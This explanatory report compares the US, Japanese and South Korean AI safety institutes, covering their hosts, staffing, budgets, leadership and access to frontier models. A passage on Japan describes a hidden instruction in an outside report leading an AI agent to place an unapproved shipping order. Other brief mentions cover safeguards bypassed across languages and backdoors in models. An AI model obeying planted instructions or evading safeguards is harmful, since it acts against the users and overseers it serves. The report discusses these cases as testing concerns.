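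According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately or kept them classified, so the comparison is better evidence of its public record than of its skill.

### Directors and decisions in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November. NIST could supply a replacement at once, but Raman also had to run the whole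 agency.

A dispute over Anthropic's models showed how little influence the centre had, even with good testers. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the centre appears to have tested the technology days before Anthropic had to take it offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, so the testers and the officials responsible worked for the same secretary. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

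NIST's distance from policy, which made it attractive to companies, may have contributed to this. Britain's technology secretary could sign a warning based on her own department's tests. In Washington the testers worked several levels below the commerce secretary, and the White House could take over the decision. A centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department might have fared no better, because many of the people competing to influence the president worked outside the department.

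### Closer to the White House, and perhaps out of NIST

In about April 2026, Lutnick had already asked the White House's Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre jointly, according to a report relayed by CNA. In the same report, a White House official attributed the planned move of three senior officials to coordination problems with Commerce. By November, two former officials told the Associated Press, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which left NIST with less control over the centre's work.

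Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case partly supports the second view, since the UK institute gained a direct line to the prime minister and its funding rose. But Britain's leaders used the institute's findings publicly, while the American administration had stopped the centre from publishing its own.

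An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gives the centre a clearer place. Agencies must design a voluntary framework in which a developer can let the government examine a new frontier model as much as 30 days ahead of its other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licences or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CNA reported that the centre plays a role in the framework, but its access to models still depends on developers' consent.

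The White House accord of September 2026 relies on private auditors. Its signatories promised to hire these auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of the year, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz. An independent committee will judge whether the companies have kept to the accord, and they want it to meet by 31 January 2027. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the promises itself, so the centre had no announced part in enforcing them.

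The centre also has no obvious role in the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research programme, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). None of them comes from Commerce or NIST. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report could lead to a larger job for the centre, or to another agency getting that job.

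A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require reviews of powerful models. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models. The NSA already has the security clearances and secrecy that such work requires, but it would be a less natural partner for open research with universities and companies.

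Obernolte's bill would order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a standalone agency within the department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had also discussed the departments of Energy, War and State. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers, whereas Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a safety mission. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a new federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation would run under contract. The new centre could set salaries more freely than a government agency, but would still depend on federal money.

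Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the old Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a new version of Obernolte's bill would start in a committee with a Democratic chair. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat in 2026, had said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

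## A secretariat inside a government IT agency: Japan

Japan opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. By J-AISI's own count, it was the third AI safety institute, after those of the United Kingdom and the United States. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, had asked for it two months earlier, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides on strengthening the institute. The government placed J-AISI's secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that advises companies on cybersecurity and promotes digital skills. IPA already had a payroll, offices and the legal power to sign contracts, which probably explains how J-AISI could open so quickly.

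IPA appears to have changed its English name in 2026 while keeping the acronym. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a 14 May presentation by one of J-AISI's chief researchers, still used the old name. A J-AISI (2026) overview dated 1 July uses "Innovation Platform Agency" on two slides and a version of the old name on a third. The change probably came between those dates, and J-AISI remained within IPA.

### One secretariat under twelve ministries

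Twelve ministries and agencies and five other public bodies take part in J-AISI. The twelve include the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, and the ministries of defence, health, agriculture and foreign affairs. Four of the other five are research institutes for industrial science (AIST), communications technology (NICT), informatics (NII) and the natural sciences (RIKEN). The fifth is IPA, which also hosts J-AISI.

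Two committees oversee the secretariat. A council of the ministries, led by the Cabinet Office, reviews government policy on AI safety and receives J-AISI's plans and results. A steering committee, chaired by J-AISI's director, assesses its projects. The Cabinet Office leads on J-AISI's policy but does not supervise IPA, the agency that houses J-AISI's staff. IPA answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

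J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares this arrangement with Britain's. The British government put its institute in a ministry to unify policy and technical decisions. In Japan, the ministries issue directives, and J-AISI investigates evaluation methods and standards on their behalf. J-AISI saw an advantage in belonging to a government agency because it could promote AI safety policy directly, but by its own account, others make the policy decisions.

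Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's director, has led the institute since it opened and is still group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. She began her career at IBM Japan's research laboratory. She knows how companies use AI from her job at Sompo, but she presumably can't give J-AISI all her time.

### J-AISI's own diagnosis

In March 2026 J-AISI reported about 30 staff, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at the US centre and 200 at the UK institute. A week later the Cabinet Office counted 31, some of whom also held posts at IPA or RIKEN. The secretariat divided them among six teams, or about five people each. Only the technology team listed technical verification among its tasks, which also included surveys, guides, a map of AI safety activities and international coordination.

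J-AISI blamed part of its difficulty on limits on civil servants' pay, which affect what it can offer AI specialists, who are scarce in Japan and abroad. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose many partners have different information rules and computer systems. It wrote that its layered governance made it hard to respond flexibly and promptly.

If a developer lent J-AISI a confidential model and J-AISI wanted help from a RIKEN specialist, the two bodies would need an agreement before testing could start. RIKEN would have its own rules on storing the model and its own approved computers. Several ministries on the council might also want a say if the test concerned cyber-attacks or weapons. The UK institute can settle more of these questions inside one ministry.

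The breadth of J-AISI's work added to the strain. It has to respond to ministries, engineers and foreign partners, and it has taken on subjects far from frontier testing, such as data quality and the duties of a company's chief AI officer.

The US centre had run dozens of evaluations with at most about twice as many people, which suggests that a small staff was not the only problem. But it also had well-known safety researchers and testing agreements with developers, so the comparison cannot show that IPA was a worse host than NIST.

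### The Cabinet Office's harsher view

On 7 April 2026 the Cabinet Office told a meeting of government officials that it judged J-AISI to lack the staff and resources for technical evaluation, and to be unable to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. It said institutes in other countries had dedicated test facilities and computing power, and examined frontier models before release.

The Cabinet Office also found that J-AISI had not become the "command centre" of the national laboratories. The laboratories had the expertise in AI safety, and J-AISI only used their results. NII, for example, produced a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI had also begun to hire companies, including the electronics group NEC, to do technical work.

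The Cabinet Office found a complete gap in J-AISI's national security work. The institute did not examine models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer users' opinions, or backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. The US centre had taken on similar work in June 2025. The Cabinet Office attributed J-AISI's weaknesses to a shortage of people and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

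The Cabinet Office had reasons to be severe, since it was arguing for a larger institute and considering a proposal to give itself partial control of J-AISI. It also led the council above J-AISI, so it bore some responsibility for the arrangement it criticised. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of resources, while J-AISI, which was closest to the daily work, also blamed its structure, including its placement inside another agency.

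### Guides, a testing tool and joint exercises

J-AISI's record supports much of the Cabinet Office's criticism, since guides are its largest output. The most important one sets out what to look for when evaluating an AI system, under six headings: human-centred design, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Another explains red teaming. J-AISI added detailed procedures and sample reports to that guide in March 2025, after a trial on a prototype AI system. The trial gave the guide some practical basis, but a prototype is much easier to test than a frontier model.

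J-AISI also compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk management framework, according to *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (Murakami, 2026). J-AISI first matched the definitions of seven elements of trustworthy AI, then examined how each document used its main terms. The two differed slightly in emphasis but not in substance, and NIST published the comparison. A company that follows one document can use the comparison to see how far it meets the other. The work took careful reading and no computing power, so it suited a small secretariat in an IT promotion agency.

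In September 2025, J-AISI released a free evaluation tool, with its source code and data, that companies can run on their own AI systems or adapt. It was meant to help companies that had struggled to turn the guides into tests, because choosing questions and test data takes specialist knowledge and trial and error. The tool mainly covers systems built on large language models.

J-AISI wrote that it had developed the tool released in September. The Cabinet Office reported that J-AISI had hired NEC and other companies to develop a tool that automatically checks an AI system for harmful output, and had published it in the institute's name. The Cabinet Office didn't name this tool, but the description fits the September release. If they are the same, contractors did at least a large part of the development, so the tool is weak evidence that J-AISI's own staff can build one.

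An institute can reasonably contract out work, and the US centre also left some published tests to Scale AI. But the American staff had run many evaluations of their own, so they could judge an outside company's work from experience. In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force with about ten companies to collect feedback on the tool and discuss improvements. The participants' experience will help companies check their own products, but a government needs different skills to test someone else's model.

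The joint testing exercises of the International Network are better evidence of J-AISI's technical capacity. After a first exercise in 2024, members held a second on evaluating models in different languages. They presented early results in Paris in February 2025, and released the reports on the second and third exercises at their Vancouver meeting that July.

Language is a good subject for a joint exercise because a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in Japanese. People who know both languages have to translate the questions and judge the answers, so a small institute can contribute language skills that a better-funded British or American team may lack.

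In the same slides, the Cabinet Office found J-AISI unable to evaluate models and credited it with leading the Network's work on joint tests. Both judgements can be right, because an institute can coordinate an exercise while other bodies supply the data and run many of the tests. NII's dataset may have been used in the joint tests, though the Cabinet Office did not link the two. Singapore's institute published the detailed reports, and J-AISI's status report does not explain how the members divided the work.

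J-AISI has also taken part repeatedly in an international red-teaming challenge in Singapore, and in January 2026 it brought Japanese security companies with it. It had clearly gained some practical experience by then, so the Cabinet Office's verdict was a little too sweeping. But J-AISI had still not shown that it could test a frontier model without outside help.

### From 30 people towards 200

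A committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party published emergency proposals for J-AISI on 19 December 2025, before either assessment appeared. The committee took the UK institute as its benchmark and wanted developers around the world to commission J-AISI to test their frontier models before release. Under the proposals, J-AISI would rely at first on other public bodies and companies, and build its own capacity later.

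The committee asked the government to double J-AISI's staff to 60 as a first step, and to have every ministry lend people to it. It also wanted J-AISI to be able to hire experts itself, at salaries above those of civil servants. It proposed that the Cabinet Office share control of J-AISI's work with J-AISI's existing supervisors, and that the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry provide regular funding.

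On the same day, the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told two of her ministers to aim for 200 people, "on a par with Britain". Four days later, the Cabinet approved a national AI plan that called for only about twice the current staff, which matched the party's figure of 60.

The Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap sets targets of 60 staff by the end of fiscal 2026, in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200. Even if J-AISI keeps to the roadmap, after three years it will have half the prime minister's figure, and the UK institute may have grown further by then. Headcount is also an imperfect measure of technical capacity, because an institute could reach 200 by adding administrators. The Cabinet Office counted only about 90 technical specialists among the UK institute's 200 staff.

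Thirteen of the new people would be officials seconded from ministries to J-AISI for one or two years. In February the government began asking ministries for officials who could start between April and July, and in April it was still arranging the posts. Three would handle administration and one would deal with foreign institutes. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for areas such as health care, robotics and finance. Three would cover AI security and defence matters, and one would survey how people use AI.

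Few of these posts call for testing experience. If all 13 secondees arrived, J-AISI would still have about 44 people and would have to find the other 16 itself. The Cabinet Office reported that J-AISI was recruiting researchers and engineers for this purpose. Secondees could still help indirectly by taking over administrative work, but they would leave after a year or two with what they had learned. Their return would benefit the ministries, since the party also wanted to train AI safety specialists across government.

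J-AISI's funding grew faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the 380 million yen in the previous year's supplementary budget. At the exchange rates in the Cabinet Office's slides, this is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the UK institute's annual budget and almost six times the US centre's usual yearly allocation. But supplementary budgets fund one round of work, and an institute needs a regular budget to offer permanent jobs.

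The Cabinet Office planned to spend the money on evaluation methods, a dedicated test facility and computing power. Some would go to safety checks on Japanese-language output, and some to guidelines and tools for AI agents. AIST would study the safety of robots that work alongside people. For frontier models, the plan included only a study of how to evaluate them before release and first steps towards a test facility.

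The new money may not build much capacity inside J-AISI. In one project for AI agents and benchmarks, the Cabinet Office transfers funds to the economy ministry, which passes them to IPA as an operating grant. IPA then pays private companies to do the work. A small team probably could not spend the money well any other way, since it cannot write every tool itself. But unless J-AISI's own staff work alongside the contractors, much of the expertise will stay with the companies.

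Reforming J-AISI's structure is slower. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that sharing control would require a change in the law, and planned to study this and regular funding by the end of spring. The plan did not include higher pay, although J-AISI had blamed pay for its hiring problems. In July, IPA was still under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency alone.

It is unclear whether shared control would help. The office that leads J-AISI's council would gain authority over the institute's work and have to help fund it. But J-AISI, which had already complained of too many layers, would have one more supervisor. The change would help most if the Cabinet Office took over decisions that now require several ministries to agree.

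By July 2026 J-AISI had reorganised its secretariat from six teams into three, responsible for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. No team had "evaluation" in its name in March, so the change fits the new priorities. The July overview gives no headcount, and the last published total is about 30 people, from March, so it is unclear whether J-AISI was close to 60 by late 2026.

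### Three kinds of institute, and a Japanese mixture

The Cabinet Office and Murakami sorted other countries' institutes into three types before explaining what Japan wanted. In the British and American type, the government builds its own ability to evaluate models. In the European type, to which the Cabinet Office assigned France, the government works through the AI Act and market rules. In the third type, which they associated with Singapore, Canada and South Korea, the government relies on open-source software and the research community to help put AI into use.

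Japan wants to combine the best parts of all three types. Companies and public bodies would create benchmarks together, and the government would be able to run them itself. J-AISI would give technical help with guidelines and, where necessary, laws. The classification is simplified and groups institutes by what they do, not by where governments put them. It places the UK and US institutes in the same type even though they have different kinds of host, so Japanese officials evidently did not think that testing models in-house required a particular one.

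The mixture is a lot for a small team to handle. In March 2026 Murakami told companies working with J-AISI that she wanted the institute to evaluate AI itself, as the British one did, and to move beyond language models to AI agents and AI-controlled robots.

One of her examples was an agent that plans production for a company. Someone hides an instruction in an outside report, and the agent reads it and places a shipping order that nobody has approved. A test would have to check what the agent did along the way as well as whether it finished its task. In another, a care robot has to take a wheelchair user by a safe route that avoids the escalator, but may hold a walking child's hand and ride it.

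These subjects suit Japan's robotics industry and its ageing population, and few other institutes are likely to study them in such detail. But the same staff are needed for the tests of dangerous abilities on the Cabinet Office's roadmap, including whether a model can help make chemical or biological weapons. Officials consulted in March warned that J-AISI needed to set priorities that matched its resources.

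### Access to frontier models

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, when Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, visited Takaichi. The two organisations agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks to measure models' abilities and risks, and exchange views on future technology. The main points published by the Cabinet Office do not include access to unreleased models. J-AISI's status report five months later still described working with companies on safety evaluations as something Japan needed to explore.

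Takaichi thanked Anthropic for working with J-AISI and said in the same meeting that she hoped for more investment in Japan, including a development centre. Britain could offer Anthropic an experienced testing team in return for access, while Japan's main attractions were a large market and the prospect of a closer partnership with its government.

J-AISI does not appear to have tested a frontier model on its own by the end of 2026. Its March status report lists no such test, and its July overview describes guides, working groups and international cooperation. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI is to build its evaluation environment first, then use it to test frontier models for possible misuse, starting with models from companies that have signed agreements. J-AISI may have run confidential tests, but it would have had to do so before its planned facilities were ready.

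The government returned to the question of access on 14 July, when the Cabinet approved a revised national AI plan. The plan called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers to expand J-AISI's abilities substantially. The changes followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The government also hoped the cooperation would give it early access to new models, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which cites The Japan Times.

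The revised plan also warns against depending too much on one country or company. J-AISI will find such dependence hard to avoid, because most frontier developers are American and the US government has already taken an interest in which foreign institutes see their models first. Japan could evaluate its own companies' models without Washington's permission, but most of the risks it worries about come from more capable foreign models.

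### The draft law of November 2026

Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, could give the government a stronger basis for requesting information from developers. The law mainly promotes the use of AI, but it also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidance. J-AISI's role is to provide technical support for the investigations.

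In October 2026 the government set up a working group to review the law. At its first meeting, members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some cases and failed in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The officials' first draft divided AI systems by ability and risks by type, and proposed binding rules only where highly capable systems posed specific serious risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

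Developers in this narrow category would have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could recommend changes and then issue orders. By 18 November the working group had limited penalties to companies that ignored an order or a request for a report (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*, 2026). The rules would also apply to foreign companies. The bill, which a government panel outlined on 27 November, was apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*.

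The fines alone might have little effect, because the reported maximum is trivial for the largest AI companies. The newspaper Nikkei put it at 100 million yen, about $627,000, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), though the official outline gives no figure. The duty to answer requests for information would matter more, because some companies had refused to cooperate with voluntary inquiries.

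J-AISI might carry out technical investigations under the new law, according to Infobae. The working group put the institute's role on its agenda on 11 November. The outline leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises. If they can, J-AISI could gain a form of access that neither the UK institute nor the US centre has. Developers might then be more cautious about voluntarily sharing unfinished models with it, because its findings could lead to an order.

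The law would also create work that requires skilled testers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, and California sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Members of the Japanese working group expected models to need less computing power over time to reach a given ability, and suggested measuring abilities as well. Someone would then have to test models to decide which companies the law covers. J-AISI is the obvious candidate, but it would need many more testers than it had in March.

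The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV reports in *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* that the government aims to amend the law in next year's ordinary session of parliament. Under its roadmap, J-AISI would reach 60 people by March 2027, about when parliament could be considering the bill.

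## A department of a public research institute: South Korea

South Korea also housed its institute in an existing public body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory headquartered in Daejeon. ETRI's organisation chart places the AI Safety Institute beside laboratories for AI computing, telecommunications and virtual reality. Almost two years after it opened, the institute had only six people doing technical evaluation, even though ETRI had the kind of expertise for which J-AISI depended on other bodies.

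### Why the ministry chose ETRI

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, then-President Yoon Suk-yeol promised an AI safety institute, and his science minister announced that it would go inside ETRI. Officials visited the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. An advisory committee and a preparatory committee then worked out the institute's functions. The government wanted a "global AI safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific region".

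The reasons for choosing ETRI were probably practical. Like the American and Japanese hosts, it already had an administration, and it could also lend researchers at once. Using ETRI also meant that the ministry did not have to wait for parliament. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. But South Korea still took six months to open its institute, while Japan had opened J-AISI about two months after its prime minister asked for it.

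The ministry put the institute's offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, rather than at ETRI's headquarters. There, testers could work near the companies that might hire them and those whose products they would examine.

### The search for a director

In June 2024 the government loosened the rules that limited pay at public research institutes, allowing them to spend royalties from their own technology on staff. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* described the salary cap as effectively gone and ETRI as the biggest beneficiary, with royalty income of 101.2 billion won over three years.

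The day after the announcement, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said he wanted to recruit a leading scholar to run the new institute. He named Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at the internet company Naver's cloud business, as a candidate. Public research institutes paid much less than Naver. The head of the Institute for Basic Science, among their best-paid leaders, earned 300 million won, while Naver's chief executive had earned 600 million the year before, excluding bonuses.

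The post went to Kim Myung-joo, who still held it in November 2026. Ha became standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which steers the government's AI policy. One appointment is too little evidence to tell whether pay was the obstacle, but the reform did not bring in the industry figure ETRI's president had named.

It did not guarantee good salaries for testers either. ETRI's royalties averaged about 34 billion won a year, almost four times the safety institute's whole budget for 2026, but ETRI's many other laboratories also had a claim on them. When the institute opened, Segye Ilbo reported that its staff would be treated on a par with ETRI employees. Equal treatment avoids resentment inside ETRI but gives testers no extra reason to turn down an AI company. Asia Business Daily reported salaries as high as 200 million won at the UK institute.

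### Eight people and a consortium

The institute opened with eight people on loan from ETRI. The October plan had been for ten, along with staff from other institutions. Kim intended to have 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30, of whom about 20 would be new recruits. Segye Ilbo reported that the target date for reaching about 30 was the end of 2025.

The plan divided the institute into three offices. One handles safety policy and external cooperation, another evaluates AI systems, and a third researches safety technology. So even at full strength, only some of the 30 staff would test models.

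The institute also launched a consortium on its opening day. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum with it on policy research, evaluation and technical development, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. They planned to develop and test an AI safety framework and to respond together to international rules. Each participant explained what it could contribute, which gave the institute's team of eight some access to outside specialists. But a memorandum of this kind lets each member decide how much work to do.

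Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", and would make sure that Korean AI companies faced no obstacles abroad. That promise made it easier to get domestic companies to cooperate, but it gave foreign developers, who build most frontier models, much less reason to deal with the institute.

### Six evaluators and five servers

The best account of what followed comes from staffing and budget data that Lee Jung-heon, a National Assembly member from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the science ministry and the institute. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) reports 200 AI safety evaluation staff in Britain, 34 in the United States and only six in South Korea. ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) explains that the evaluation office had seven employees, one of whom dealt with law and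 norms. The other six ran models themselves to test whether the models could help with hacking or biological weapons, and whether users could get around their safeguards.

The headline compares different groups of people, as the table makes clear.

| Country | Staff figure | Whom it covers | Budget in 2026, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 200 | All staff; more than 100 are technical | About 121.6 |
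| United States | 34 | Staff in related work | About 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | The whole secretariat | More than 80, through a supplementary budget |
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators only | 8.9 |

A fairer comparison would be between the six and the roughly one hundred technical specialists at the UK institute, though even that favours the UK, because its figure includes researchers who do not run evaluations. Lee's count may also leave out engineers in the Korean institute's research office. The count is still a good measure of technical capacity, because these six are the people who test models.

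If the institute reached its planned 30 employees, fewer than one in four worked in the evaluation office, and much of its growth had gone into other work. J-AISI, with a similar total, had about five people on the team that handled technical verification, so neither host had produced a large testing team.

The institute was just as short of computing power. It used five servers fitted with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and rented two of the servers from a commercial cloud provider. Lee's office judged this too little to test models with trillions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which can fill most or all of a powerful server's memory. The testers would then have to run the model repeatedly with whatever memory was left.

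This limit applies mainly to models that the institute must run on its own machines, such as Chinese models with downloadable weights. Developers of closed models usually supply computing power along with access. Without this limit, open models would be the natural starting point for a small institute, because it can examine them without anyone's permission.

South Korea has plenty of these chips. The OECD's database of AI policies lists a government purchase of 13,000 in 2025 and a separate programme that lent 264 to small companies and start-ups. The institute had about 40, assuming eight per server, which is common. Giving the institute priority on the government's chips, as the UK institute has on national machines, would cost much less than building it a computing centre and would not require moving it out of ETRI.

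### ETRI's rules and the wider shortage

Lee attributes the institute's weakness to its position inside ETRI. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and the power to hire. ZDNet Korea also reported criticism that the institute had limited control over personnel and money.

The institute's dependence on ETRI extends to hiring. Its *AISI Career* page refers applicants to ETRI's recruitment site for details of vacancies. The institute seeks people with experience of jailbreaks, language-model benchmarks, nuclear systems, health care, ethics guidelines or safety-critical software, a very wide range for a team of about 30. Someone who could lead a cyber evaluation would apply through the same system as an engineer joining one of ETRI's telecommunications laboratories.

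ETRI's funding rules probably slowed hiring too. Under South Korea's project-based system, a government grant covers part of a public research institute's wage bill, and the institute earns much of the rest by winning research projects. Grants cover 60.3 per cent of personnel costs at these institutes in 2026, according to Newspim's *[2027 예산안] 과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입*. A department that wants another tester therefore has to find project money for much of the salary. Projects also have their own deadlines and deliverables, which can keep testers from working on a newly released model.

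The government is abolishing this system. Grants are due to cover 70.2 per cent of personnel costs in 2027 and all of them by 2030. The council that oversees public research institutes also planned to end "blind" hiring from March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI연구소 6월 대전 개소…'AI 연구동료' 시범운영*. Blind hiring hides details such as an applicant's university from recruiters, making researchers harder to judge. The council also wanted to widen special recruitment and introduce bonuses for outstanding researchers. These changes came too late for their effect on the September count to be clear.

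The evidence that being part of ETRI limited the institute's staffing is indirect, however. Lee's published figures cover staff, servers and budgets, not unfilled posts or rejected job offers, so they cannot show how many testers the institute lost because of pay or slow procedures. Budget alone could explain most of the staffing gap with the UK institute, which had about 14 times the Korean budget and roughly 17 times as many technical staff as South Korea had evaluators. If ETRI's rules had been a heavy extra burden, the staffing gap would probably be much wider than the budget gap.

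Public research institutes can also be generously funded. The same council that reported the hiring changes was setting up a National AI Research Institute in Daejeon to help scientists use AI in their research. The new institute's first-year budget was 40 billion won, more than four times the safety institute's budget for 2026.

For 2027 the science ministry proposed more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust, according to ET News's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). Even if the institute received all the safety and trust money, its budget would be about a quarter of the UK institute's.

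Moving the institute into the ministry, as in Britain, might not have helped. According to ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] 'AI G3' 외치지만 실무 인력 태부족…인력난 해결 '절실'*, the ministry's AI policy office had 74 people in 2026, five of whom managed chip purchases and a national computing centre together worth about 6 trillion won. The interior ministry controls the number of civil servants, and a freeze on posts can block a request for more. An institute on the British model would have avoided ETRI's rules but faced this limit on staff. The separate legal status that Lee proposes might avoid both constraints, but it would not provide the funding.

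South Korea may also have too few trained testers, whichever institution hosts its institute. Park Ji-hwan, who runs ThinkforBL, told ZDNet Korea that the country has public programmes to train AI, semiconductor and security specialists, but none with a proper curriculum for AI reliability. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in the claim.

### What ETRI supplied

ETRI's clearest contribution was the institute's first eight employees, who were nearly all of its staff apart from the director when it opened. ETRI also has a division that researches technical standards, but the division's link with the institute is harder to establish. In ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (2026), Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher in the division, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for calling their own documents standards. He argued that a document gains authority only through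 public procedures and agreement.

That experience would help the institute, because Kim wants other countries to accept Korean test results, so that a company that had passed an evaluation in South Korea would not have to repeat a similar one in each export market. This requires institutes to use comparable methods and trust one another's testers. ETRI's standards researchers know the formal side of negotiating such arrangements, but they cannot make up for a shortage of people who can carry out the tests.

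### What the institute has tested

Shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim told ZDNet Korea that it had learned to find risks before a product's release, not only after an accident. He cited its safety evaluations for the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The institute had also taken part in evaluations for the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly before they began using AI systems, and had studied the safety of AI agents with researchers in Singapore.

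These are real evaluations, and J-AISI's public record from the same period contains little like them. But the list comes from the director, without results or methods that outsiders could check. The models were also domestic, as far as Kim described them. The government pays for the foundation-model programme, so it can expect those developers to cooperate, but it has no such leverage over an American company.

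Local testing is still useful because, as Kim pointed out, the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English. Like J-AISI, the Korean institute can contribute language skills, and it can do so whether or not a developer grants early access.

Like J-AISI's director, Kim wants testers to watch an agent carry out a whole task. For cyber risk, that means tests like the UK institute's 32-step attack. These tests use far more machine time than fixed questions, so the Korean institute's five servers limit this kind of testing.

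Kim wants specialist companies to take over particular fields rather than have his own staff cover everything, because judging AI's help with chemical weapons takes different skills from studying addiction among teenagers. South Korea already has some such firms, including Selectstar, which tests the reliability of companies' AI systems. ET News's *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (2026) reports on a visit to both Selectstar and the institute.

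The institute has meanwhile taken on tasks that do not add testers to its staff. On 12 November 2026, it and the ministry launched a group of 80 members of the public to report AI errors and dangers, which institute staff will check and pass on to companies. The institute also plans to open a portal for public complaints, perhaps early in 2027. The Korea Media and Communications Commission already had money in 2026 for a platform on which people can report AI-related harm, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth*. The portal and the platform could duplicate each other. Kim considers help for people harmed by AI urgent, and public reports may reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but the institute's small staff has to verify them.

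### Access to foreign models

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on the safety of frontier AI and of AI in high-risk fields, as ET News's *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (2026) reported. They signed it at ETRI's Seoul office. The memorandum extended the science ministry's October 2025 agreement with the company.

Five months later, Kim said that getting access to models before release was still a problem. Companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, he said, and it would need diplomacy and legal arrangements as well as better skills. So the memorandum apparently had not given his staff regular access to unreleased models.

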